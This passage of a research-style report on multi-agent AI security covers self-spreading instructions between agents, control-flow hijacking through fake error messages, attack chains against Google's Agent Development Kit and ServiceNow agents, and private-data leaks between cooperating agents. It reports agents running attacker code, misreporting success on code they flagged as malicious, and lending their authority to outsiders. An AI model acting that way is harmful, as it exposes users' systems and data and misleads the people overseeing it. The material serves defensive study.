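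The first of their two experiments used a team of six coding agents. One carried the idea from the start and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans infected agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which could message the rest, because the idea often failed to spread from that second agent to the others.

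The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. An infected agent then met a new one. At each hop, the researchers divided a fixed number of meetings among the agents infected at the previous hop, so each rate is the chance of one more hop given that the earlier ones succeeded.

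Some of the messages told agents to do something specific, such as leave an advertisement in a file or run an unknown installation script. The first carrier infected its partner in 61% of meetings. For later carriers the rate depended on where they had stored the message:

| Where the carrier stored the message | Share of later carriers | Meetings that infected the partner |
|---|---|---|
| A file loaded automatically into the system prompt | 88% | 55% |
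| Another file | 12% | 17% |

Together these make up about half of all later meetings. The rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. At one half, a message passed along a single line of agents would usually stop within a few hops. But Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that a message tends to keep spreading if each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents (here, more than two), where p is the chance of infection per meeting.

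The infection rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers wrote the message into its own files, it removed the text and warned its partner. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the harmful idea in the coding team, was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with no task or settled role were the easiest to infect, while busy agents often kept working on their tasks and did not pass the message on.

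The simplest defence, a paragraph in the system prompt warning about self-spreading ideas, stopped the action messages completely. The researchers then tried to evolve messages that could get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 rounds and more than 150 candidates, none had travelled further than one hop.

That result is limited evidence, because the same search method had failed against other targets and Papadopoulos and colleagues say a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Warnings did considerably worse in tests of AgentWorm, an attack on the popular agent framework OpenClaw. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the most specific warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. AgentWorm could also spread through web links and add-ons that agents installed, and a warning about persuasive colleagues may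 be less useful there. Isolating the agents so that they could not change the host computer's configuration files reduced completed infections to zero.

Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their chains were artificial. Agents woke with little to do in a nearly empty workspace, were connected to a talkative stranger, and could edit their own system prompts. When the researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same search found no message that spread by persuasion alone. Other posts diluted the candidate messages, and agents trusted posts on a social network less than direct messages. The only moderate success came from a hybrid that relied partly on conventional malware.

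They conclude that the threat is real but currently limited, partly because attackers can often reach every agent directly and so have little need for a message that spreads. Such a message becomes valuable when the agent with the useful permissions is several hand-offs inside an organisation and nobody outside can contact it.

### What remains in memory

Suppose the orchestrator in the applicant example reads a planted instruction, writes a note to send summaries for Julie to an outside address as well, and saves it in a memory that all three agents share. The company later finds the bogus application and deletes it, but the note remains. The messaging agent may act on it the following week, and because the orchestrator wrote it, nothing in the note identifies the applicant as the source.

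Shared memory lets an instruction outlast both its source and the conversation that introduced it. The instruction can also pass from one user to another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes earlier research on assistants with several users, where one user's material can affect what the assistant does for another, sometimes without any attacker.

The effect of a stored instruction depends on how often an agent rereads it. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents, each with a private memory that retrieved the three most relevant, recent and important items. A hostile message that the system rated as unimportant disappeared within a few turns, while one that received the top rating reached every agent. In Agent Smith, each agent's memory discarded its oldest images, so a longer memory lowered γ and slowed recovery. Files that load at every start are a greater risk. AgentWorm's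 text survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested persistence.

Yang and colleagues separate containment, which stops further spread, from recovery. To recover, a defender has to find every copy of the hostile instruction and everything that agents derived from it, withdraw any permissions granted along the way, repair the stored material, and check that the system is secure again. Searching for the instruction's text won't find everything, because a summary or plan based on it may contain none of the original words. Some damage can't be undone. Microsoft's action limits stopped its test message from circulating, but they couldn't retrieve the data that six agents had already disclosed.

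Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once many agents carry a message, a defender may have to reset most of them at the same time, because any that still carry it could reinfect the clean ones. They also saw some recovery when warned agents persuaded infected partners to remove the message from their files. The studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed tested recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

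### How common spread is outside tests

Yang and colleagues caution that a failure shown in a benchmark isn't necessarily common in deployed systems. The best field evidence comes from Moltbook. Papadopoulos and colleagues took 1.4 million posts dating up to March 2026, removed a large spam campaign, and narrowed the remaining 700,000 to about 2,000 that tried to spread something. They then looked for other posts that repeated the same links or wording.

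A few accounts wrote most of the posts in each of several clusters that had first looked like outbreaks. In the most prominent cluster, seven accounts posted at such similar rates that one person probably ran them all. Some other agents followed the instruction and reposted, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did. A mock religion for agents lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, perhaps partly because humans were interested in it. The researchers found no clear case of one agent infecting a second that went on to infect a third.

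This finding is some reassurance about one public network. The search began with keywords, so it could have missed subtler messages, and public posts don't show what agents kept in their files or sent privately. The finding is also little evidence about company workflows, where agents have more reason to trust one another. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't provide the missing evidence, because no outsider had planted an instruction.

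To settle whether hostile instructions spread between agents, operators would need to trace hostile messages through working systems and publish what happened at each hand-off, including the many cases where the message presumably did not spread. The most informative measure would be how often an agent infected by another agent infects a third, since a single careless agent or a busy spammer can produce a first hop. Operators would also have to report how many other agents each infected agent could reach. Few organisations deliberately connect their agents yet, so a low count of outbreaks could simply mean that hostile messages have had few agents to reach.

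## Whether a weak agent can borrow a stronger agent's authority

A hostile instruction can do serious damage after a single hand-off if the receiving agent has permissions the sender lacks. In the applicant example, the database agent can't send an email, but it can return text to the orchestrator, which can order the messaging agent to send one. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker's power depends on both which agents the attacker can reach and what authority is reachable through them.

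### Valid steps, invalid chain

An agent can fairly easily check whether the immediate sender of a request is entitled to make it. But when a candidate's planted instruction moves through the applicant system, every hand-off can pass this check even though nobody authorized the candidate to have an email sent.

Let O be the party whose wishes a request really serves, let S be the agent that makes the final request, and let R(X) be the set of actions that X may ask for. The last agent in the chain can check that

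action ∈ R(S)

but the chain as a whole is legitimate only if

action ∈ R(O)

The first condition doesn't imply the second, because S may have far more rights than O. In a normal run, O is the user, who may ask for a Slack message to Julie. If the orchestrator has followed an instruction planted by the candidate, O is the candidate, and the order that reaches the messaging agent may look just as ordinary.

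Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorization failure, which happens when a request loses its origin, purpose or scope as agents pass it along. The orchestrator's instruction doesn't show that a stranger wrote part of the text it is based on (origin). Records that the database agent released for a summary may end up in an email to an outsider (purpose), and permission to send Julie one message may become permission to write to anyone (scope). Some proposed systems attach this information to each delegated task, but Yang and colleagues still consider it an open problem to preserve the information when a model rewords the task and to withdraw permissions after they have spread.

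### Control-flow hijacking

In control-flow hijacking, hostile content changes which agents and tools a system calls, or in what order, so that the system takes actions the attacker chose. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) defines it through the system's action trace, the list of everything its agents do. The trace is normal until an agent reads the hostile document, then contains the attacker's actions.

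The attack relies on the difference between data and metadata. Data is the content that agents produce, such as a summary. Metadata is information about how the work is going, such as progress updates and error messages, which an orchestrator uses to decide which agent to call next. The hostile content in the experiments imitated an error message. The agent that read it reported the error as the result of its work, and the orchestrator then tried to fix it by calling an agent that could run code.

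This is an instance of the confused deputy problem, because the reading agent turns an outsider's request into what looks like a genuine report from another agent. It is hard to prevent because much of an orchestrator's usefulness comes from recovering from errors.

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They ran AutoGen with three kinds of orchestration. Magentic-One keeps a written record of the task and chooses the next agent at each step, Selector also chooses the next agent at each step but keeps no record, and round-robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now obsolete.

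In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page, which led it to download a malicious file. An attempt succeeded if the system then ran the attacker's code, which would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers tried three styles of fake error and two wordings of the user's request, with ten runs of each combination.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
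|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round-robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| User openly asks for the harmful action (average across systems) | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

The paper gives averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems. Most of these are lower than what the figures above average to, so the rates are best treated as rough.

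GPT-4o never carried out the harmful action when a user openly asked for it (last row), yet systems built on GPT-4o did so in 58% to 90% of the hijacking attempts. This difference matters more than the exact rates, because a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests would have given GPT-4o a perfect score. The high rates for round-robin show that fixing the order of agents gives little protection if one of them runs code.

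Other kinds of hostile content worked too. A malicious file already on the computer succeeded in 58% to 77% of attempts on AutoGen and CrewAI, but only 3% on MetaGPT. A web page containing only a screenshot of the attack text succeeded in 27% to 36% of attempts on AutoGen. The attack occasionally worked when the researchers read the text aloud in a video. On CrewAI, they also tried to steal personal data instead of running code. Stealing data took more steps and succeeded in 3% to 65% of attempts, depending on the models and on how the content arrived.

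In several runs, the system caused harm even though one of its agents had objected. One AutoGen agent refused to write malicious code, so the agent responsible for reading files wrote some itself, with a comment warning that nobody should run it. A third agent then ran it. In some CrewAI runs, the coding agent noted beside the code that it was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. These objections had no effect because they never reached the agent that made the decision, or because another agent treated them as an obstacle to finishing the task.

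Triedman and colleagues present control-flow hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection, partly because three injection templates from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems. That comparison is narrow. The fake errors are also text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions, so they could just be better injections than the older templates. The baselines were harmless tasks, openly harmful requests and those templates. None of them gave one agent all the same tools, so the experiments don't show how much dividing the work added to the risk.

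### Results on newer models

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested five much newer models on reconstructions of publicly reported incidents, but did not rerun the attacks above. The models were two versions of GPT-5.6 ("luna" and "sol"), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All but two of the 108 reconstructions had at least one control, which was normally identical except that it lacked the cause given in the original report. For a prompt injection, the control replaced the planted text with neutral text of the same length.

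Researchers reconstructed twelve prompt injection attacks on commercial products. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, but only 2 of 180 sessions ended in harm. That harm rate is far lower than the rates in 2025, though flaws in the reconstructions probably explain part of the drop. The researchers then reran eight of the attacks after changes such as restoring missing product details. Between zero and four of these succeeded against each of the five models, and five succeeded against the older GPT-4.1 mini.

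The results for incidents involving several agents were less reassuring. In these reconstructions, harm meant that a privileged agent acted for an outsider. In seven of the nine, the five models together caused significantly more harm when the blamed cause was present than when it was absent. In one, where agents sent out account balances from a shared workspace, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 20 of 30 repeated sessions and in none of 60 control sessions.

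Nine reconstructions are a small sample, and Wang and colleagues chose them from incidents that someone had thought worth reporting. The seven positive results show that newer models can still lend their authority to an outsider. They don't show that a single agent would have resisted, because the controls removed the cause blamed for each incident but kept the agents working together.

The models also caused harm far less often when the attack was an instruction in outside content, such as an email (0% to 28% of sessions), than when it was a malicious or altered tool or add-on, often one the user had installed (49% to 73%). Some of those add-ons did harm as soon as an agent called them, so the model had little chance to resist. Still, a request from a fellow agent is arguably closer to an add-on than to an email, since it also arrives through a channel the user set up.

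### Google's Agent Development Kit

A case from June 2026 shows how strangers can use an agent's authority in a real software project. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) examined the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building agents. Lisichkin wrote the article for Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems.

The repository is on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a problem or a "pull request" to propose a change to the code. A triage agent read new pull requests from the public. Its only three tools let it read, label and comment on a pull request. The repository also had more powerful automated workflows that only trusted people were supposed to start. When a member or collaborator posted a comment addressed to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, one of these workflows passed the comment to the agent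 as its prompt.

The weakness was the triage agent's account, which Google's team had set up as an ordinary user account with collaborator status instead of a bot identity. The agent's comments therefore passed the check for trusted people, and a stranger who could influence their wording could give instructions to an agent reserved for maintainers. The two agents had no direct connection, and neither needed information about the other.

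Lisichkin tested the idea in a copy of the workflows with test accounts. The triage agent ignored the planted request at first, but complied once the request looked like a normal part of handling a contribution. Its comment then started the privileged workflow. Another researcher had already got the triage agent in Google's own repository to post text of the researcher's choosing. However, Lisichkin showed the triage agent triggering the privileged agent only in the copy.

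The privileged agent also had more power than its designers seem to have intended. They had connected it to a limited set of GitHub functions, but a missing setting let it run other commands, which an attacker could use to steal the workflow's temporary access token. The token didn't let its holder change the code, but it did let them edit other people's comments, approve changes under the name of GitHub's automation account, dismiss reviews and alter labels. In the test copy, Lisichkin used these powers to make it look as if a trusted person had requested an automated review of a pull request and the reviewer had approved it. A maintainer might then have merged malicious code, believing it had been reviewed.

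The second finding had the same structure. Over the weekend after the first discovery, the repository gained two new workflows. In one, an agent analysed issues from the public, using the same collaborator account. In the other, an agent wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted person requested it in a comment, and the first agent could post that comment. A filter meant to restrict the code-writing agent to safe commands could be bypassed, and that agent's machine held the collaborator account's long-lived token, a Google API key and a Google Cloud key. Lisichkin recorded a demonstration of the full chain, from a planted issue to the theft of the account's token.

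Several things limited the damage an attacker could have done. In the first case, a person still had to merge the malicious change. In the second, Lisichkin couldn't tell from outside whether the stolen token would have let an attacker change the main code directly. Google said that code also went through an internal import and review before it reached the company's codebase. The Google Cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, but in a project dedicated to managing GitHub.

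Google confirmed on 9 July that it had hardened the repository. The workflows in the second report were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed on 21 July that it had fixed that issue. Google paid no reward for the first report because a maintainer would have had to merge the change. Its programme doesn't pay for supply-chain attacks, which reach users through a product's code, if they depend on deceiving a person. It gave Lisichkin an honourable mention instead. It had not decided on a reward for the second report when Lisichkin published the article in August.

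Google's reason fairly describes the final harm, which depended on a person's mistake. But the workflow's check for trusted people had failed before any maintainer was involved. The maintainer was also a weaker safeguard than usual, because the attack would have filled the record with false evidence that the code was safe.

### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another when one of them can't finish a task alone. AppOmni, a security company that sells a monitoring product for such agents, found that an attacker could exploit this by planting text in a ticket.

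In AppOmni's demonstration, the attacker was a user who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. An administrator asked an agent, whose job was to read and summarise tickets, to categorise the attacker's ticket. Text planted in the ticket led that agent to recruit a second agent that could change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, which the attacker could read. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

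The attacker borrowed the second agent's ability to change records and the administrator's right to read the restricted ticket. By default, the agents run with the rights of the person who starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read, so the attacker only had to wait for an administrator to start one.

By default, ServiceNow agents deployed to the same chat channel joined the same team and could recruit one another. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni says the attacks worked only when tools could run without human approval. It recommends smaller teams, and human approval for tools that change records or send email.

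This failure seems to depend heavily on the model. None of the five newer models repeated it in Wang and colleagues' main tests. After the researchers revised the reconstruction, GPT-4.1 mini caused harm in at least five of ten sessions.

Pillar claims that the Google case was the first practical exploitation of one agent by another in a real production system. The Hacker News (2025) reported AppOmni's findings in November 2025, about nine months before Lisichkin's article, so whether Pillar was first depends on what "production" means. AppOmni attacked agents it had set up itself in a commercial product. Lisichkin found the weakness in a live repository but demonstrated the first chain in a copy. Neither describes an attacker carrying out the whole chain against a real victim.

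### Are these ordinary permission errors?

These cases arguably have more to do with conventional configuration mistakes than with agents. Google gave a bot a trusted person's account and left out a setting, and ServiceNow chose permissive defaults. AppOmni's Aaron Costello told The Hacker News that the ServiceNow problem "isn't a bug in the AI" and followed from the default configuration. Conventional mistakes played an even larger part in another Google case. According to Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, an attacker could gain editor access to a Google Cloud project by planting an instruction in a public GitHub issue, because of a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools.

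Wang and colleagues provide some support for this objection. Among 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests, only two were prompt injections and 62 involved no attacker. A common cause was "unchecked authority", in which an agent took a drastic step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. In the reconstructions, unchecked authority caused harm more often than untrusted instructions did for all five models (in 32% of sessions against 7% for GPT-5.6-luna, for example).

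An ordinary software check could also be very effective. In one reconstruction, a tool changed after the user had approved it. When the approval applied to the tool's name, 15 of 16 sessions ended in harm, compared with none of 16 when the software checked the tool's current description against the approved one at every call.

The objection is right about the remedy in the Google case. Giving the triage agent a separate identity that the workflows didn't trust would have closed the route without stopping triage. But a conventional review of permissions could easily have missed the problem, because posting a comment looks like one of the least dangerous things an account can do. A stranger gains nothing from a bot's ability to post fixed messages, but can influence the wording of comments written by a language model, and in this repository a comment with the right wording worked as a command.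 Writing for Google, Saboo and Dong (2026) make the related argument in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that because a model chooses its next steps from ordinary language, security at the edge of a system can't monitor how the agent behaves inside it.

Correcting permissions is a less complete defence against the attacks that Triedman and colleagues tested. A coding assistant needs to read outside material and run code, so its builder may be unable to remove any permission without losing something the user wants. The builder can restrict when untrusted content may influence which agent acts next, or ask a person to approve risky actions. When Wang and colleagues had a simulated user confirm actions, none of the 135 sessions ended in harm, though they didn't try attacks adapted to this defence. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared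 with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it, although the two sets of tasks were different.

Google took a sensible precaution by separating the job of reading strangers' pull requests from that of carrying out maintainers' orders. If one agent had done both, an attacker would have had to fool only that agent, with no second workflow to reach. The shared trust in one account largely undid this protection, but these cases do not show that dividing work among agents was a mistake.

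## Whether private information leaks during cooperation

Cooperation requires disclosure, so an agent can give away a secret without obeying a hostile instruction or using authority it shouldn't have. An agent scheduling a meeting has to reveal some of its user's free hours, a negotiating agent has to indicate what its side would accept, and an orchestrator has to describe the work it hands out. A hostile partner can exploit this by asking for a little more than the task needs during an otherwise ordinary conversation.

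In the 970 simulated runs of *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), agents disclosed protected information far more often in turns that asked them to confirm something (25.9%) than in other kinds of turn (0.9% to 2.7%). Most first disclosures came by the third turn.

### Two harmless answers

Suppose a company plans to make one member of a ten-person team redundant, and HR has called that person, Priya, to a meeting on Thursday at two. The room-booking agent tells anyone who asks that HR has the small room at that hour for a redundancy meeting with someone on the team. Priya's calendar agent tells colleagues' agents that she is busy then. Neither answer alone identifies Priya as the person being made redundant, but together they suggest that she is.

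A partner who asks all ten calendar agents about the same hour learns more. If only Priya is busy, she must be the person the partner is trying to identify. If three people are busy, including Priya, the chance that she is that person rises from one in ten to one in three. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this kind of loss as mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the agents' outputs reduces uncertainty about a secret. Identifying one person among ten takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and one among three takes about 1.6, so the answers in the second case revealed about 1.7 bits.

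The system's final answer ("The meeting is on Friday at ten") reveals nothing private, but checking it alone would miss any internal message in which Priya's agent explained why she was busy. To find out what leaked, a company has to examine the final answer, the system's internal messages and files, and what someone could infer by combining answers that were each permitted. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, finds that controls on individual steps are least effective against leaks from combined answers.

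### Data that reaches an outsider

Naik and colleagues' OMNI-LEAK experiments tested whether an attacker without access to employees' social security numbers could obtain them by planting text in a public table of the same database. When a user with access to the private table asked a harmless question, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent might read the planted text and fetch the numbers. For the attack to succeed, the database agent then had to get the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them to the attacker. The access rules allowed the retrieval, as designed, because this user was entitled to the data.

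The researchers wrote ten attacks, each with one version for an attacker who knew the database's layout and another for one who didn't. They ran every version ten times for each combination of five questions and three database sizes, or 3,000 runs per model. An attack succeeded only if the correct data reached the attacker's address.

| Model | Runs per leak, layout known | Runs per leak, layout unknown |
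|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Naik and colleagues warn that even a leak rate of one in 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This timeline assumes that each person makes one query a day and that every query retrieves the planted text. Even then, the probability of at least one leak in those 500 queries is only 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

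They also ran a version without the notification agent, in which the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table. They tested the database agent alone and with an orchestrator between it and the user. Adding the orchestrator made this leak more likely for some models but not all. GPT-4.1 leaked once in 167 to 250 runs without the orchestrator and once in 42 to 63 with it. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked without the orchestrator but did so once in 78 to 500 runs with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was no more vulnerable with the orchestrator, and o4-mini showed no clear pattern.

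A strong orchestrator didn't make up for a weak specialist. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, the original email attack succeeded once every 6 to 16 runs. The database agent reworded the planted instruction, which hid its purpose from the orchestrator. With the two models swapped, the attack succeeded at most once every 84 runs.

### Messages that nobody checks

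OMNI-LEAK counts only data that leaves the system. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) also examines what agents tell one another. Its 1,000 tasks cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers, and needed only three of them. Any other field that appeared counted as a leak, even in a message between two agents on the same task. A language model detected most of the leaks, and an expert who reviewed 100 of them agreed with 94.

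Five models (Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

| Where an unneeded private field appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
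| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, or about three in five of the runs that leaked at all, the final answer was clean but the messages or memory contained a leak. Anyone who checked only final answers would miss these leaks and conclude that dividing the work had improved privacy. GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps, with leaks in 17.2% of final answers and in the internal messages of 76.8% of runs.

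Common defences also miss most internal leaks. In a separate test without attackers, filtering the final answer cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced leaks in the final answer to 19%, but internal leaks only to 29%.

In most of these leaks, one agent gives another more information than the task needs, but no outsider sees it, so they are not breaches in the usual sense. For example, a scheduling agent might pass a patient's full record to another agent. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that oversharing still gives a compromised agent more to steal. The models tested are also old by now, so the difference in leak rates between channels is probably a better guide to current systems than the rates themselves.

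### Leaks by combination

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests whether an attacker can infer private information by combining what several agents each know. In one example, one agent knows John's customer number, another knows that the customer with that number bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third has insurance records showing no diagnosed heart condition. An attacker who questions all three can infer that John is privately worried about his heart.

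Across 119 scenarios, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of harmful cases when the defending agents only reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for which agents to ask and what to ask them, so the 60% figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

Agents that also considered what the questioner might be trying to infer refused 89% to 97% of the sensitive questions. But their success rate on harmless tasks that needed the same kind of combination fell from roughly 64% to 76% down to 53% to 62%. A better compromise was to have the agents pool their records of past questions and let any one of them veto an answer. With this approach, they blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions and completed 66% to 70% of the harmless tasks. However, the pooled record is an internal channel containing private information, so it also needs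 protection.

### What agents lose by saying less

Calendar scheduling gives a fairly clean measure of the cost of silence, because a program can calculate the best possible timetable. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, gave five agents separate private calendars of 16 slots and had them arrange five meetings, each with three participants. To measure disclosure, they assumed that an observer begins with a 50% belief that any slot is taken. If the belief about slot k ends at bₖ, the disclosure is

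Σₖ |bₖ − 0.5|

The first tests used conventional scheduling programs, whose fixed message formats make it clear exactly what each message reveals. The scores below exclude a fixed allowance for necessary communication and come from tasks in which moving any appointment carried the same penalty.

| What the program reveals | Meetings scheduled | Disclosure score |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of using every slot, sent to one organiser | 100% | 12.40 |
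| Ratings of up to 12 proposed slots at a time | 100% | 25.05 |
| Only whether each proposed slot is possible | 62.2% | 0.12 |
| Ratings of at most two proposed slots at a time | 45.8% | 0.00 |

The two programs that disclosed the least failed to schedule a large share of the meetings. The one that disclosed the least also stopped searching sooner, so low disclosure alone may not explain its result. But the top two rows show that agents can disclose about half as much and still schedule every meeting.

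Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scheduled 77% to 93% of their meetings in the same tasks, and none revealed the private reason for an appointment. When some appointments were harder to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini disclosed little but caused the most avoidable disruption, apparently because it rarely told its partners which changes would be disruptive. Llama 4 Maverick disclosed even less and caused the least disruption, so the kind of information an agent withholds seems to matter more than the amount.

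Agents also disclosed other people's information. In 504 earlier games, a keyword search flagged almost 7,000 of 36,858 messages as passing on a third agent's availability. Even if a person's own agent is discreet, any fact it shares with another agent can be passed on.

Keeping facts private is harder in negotiation because those facts affect the outcome. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations between three to seven agents, none of them hostile. Without being told which facts were sensitive, GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of them and GPT-4 61.4%, counting hints as well as full disclosures. Explicit instructions reduced these rates only to 25.0% and 56.0%.

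Agents reached agreement less often when given the instructions. The rate fell from 13.5% to 9.2% of negotiations for GPT-4 and from 7.9% to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though agreements were so rare that these measurements are weak. Juneja and colleagues also report that task scores tended to rise with leakage. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally had the highest scores, so a more capable negotiator may need to reveal less.

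In AgentLeak, removing unneeded fields from internal messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% and task success from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a separate set of 50 tasks, success was only 35% to 65% under a ban on sharing any sensitive data. Sharing only what each task needs is the better policy, provided someone can specify those needs in advance.

### Partners from different organisations

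When an agent sends another agent more private information than the task requires, it may break a rule without harming anyone if both agents belong to the same company. If the receiving agent belongs to another company, the same message discloses that information to an outsider. The AgentLeak rates don't apply directly to messages between companies, since a model might be more careful with another company's agent, but they show how much some agents share by default.

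Even a partner that hasn't been compromised can exploit what it hears. An agent that learns the other side's budget can use it to get its own user a better price. Reid and colleagues expect such misaligned incentives to cause new failures once organisations' agents deal with one another. A partner may also try to extract the other system's prompts and structure. Liwen Wang and colleagues studied such extraction in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

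Neither organisation can normally see the other's logs or permissions. Priya's employer can record that its agent told a supplier's agent she was busy, but not who else at the supplier can read the answer, how long the supplier keeps it, or what the supplier combines it with. If a landlord runs the room-booking agent, neither the landlord nor the employer sees both of the answers that together expose her. As Yang and colleagues point out, claims about a defence can cover only the interactions it can observe, and a wider view requires more trust in whoever has it.

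Sharing logs would help with investigations but could spread private information further. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked a sample of 100 tasks and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had logged unneeded private data in 85 of them. Each organisation can at least limit what its own agent reveals, even without the other's help. For example, the room-booking agent could reply only that the room is taken.

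### Careless or manipulated?

A leak alone doesn't show that a partner caused it. The most direct test is to replay the task many times, with the partner's suspicious messages in some runs and neutral ones in the others. If the agent leaks only with the suspicious messages, the partner manipulated it, but if it leaks equally often in both, it leaks without being manipulated.

By this standard, the leaks in AgentLeak look like carelessness. Internal messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. But El Yagoubi and colleagues write that attacks raise the risk well above its ordinary level, and report that 79.9% of attacks succeeded. That figure counts any leak of a private field during an attack as a success, so it can include leaks that would have happened anyway.

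A yes-or-no measure could also hide an attacker's effect. If the agent would have disclosed a phone number anyway, and the attacker got it to disclose a diagnosis instead, both outcomes count as a leak. Investigators need to know which facts the agent disclosed, to whom, and whether it volunteered them. The leaks in OMNI-LEAK are easy to classify as attacks because carelessness can't plausibly explain why a question about Mark's department ends with social security numbers being sent to an outside address.

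A partner agent's intentions are harder to establish when it belongs to another organisation, because that organisation holds the logs of its instructions. A single request for confirmation is weak evidence of bad intent, since honest agents routinely confirm things. The evidence would be much stronger if a supplier's agent checked ten calendars for the same hour and never booked a meeting.

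## Whether a group of agents can outvote or expose a hostile member

A hostile agent can do harm by getting the group to accept a false answer, even if it steals no data and borrows no permissions. Access rules offer little protection against this, because the agent may be entitled to give its opinion. The other members have to outvote it, or find it and remove it.

### Safety in numbers

Suppose five agents review a proposed code change and vote on whether it is safe. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three agents are, which has a probability of

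10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1%

If one agent is hostile and always votes for the wrong answer, at least three of the other four must be right:

4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴ ≈ 94.8%

The group is now wrong about six times as often, but it is still more reliable than any single member. A second hostile agent removes that advantage, because the group is then right only when all three honest agents are right, which happens 72.9% of the time.

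Majority voting also loses its advantage when the honest agents copy their answers from the same source. If that source is right 90% of the time, the four honest agents are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right 90% of the time whatever the hostile agent does.

Most groups probably fall somewhere between independence and copying. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always err together. Judged by how much the share of wrong votes varies by chance, n agents are worth about

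n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, five agents are worth 2.8, and no number of agents is worth more than five. Adding copies of the same model therefore soon stops helping.

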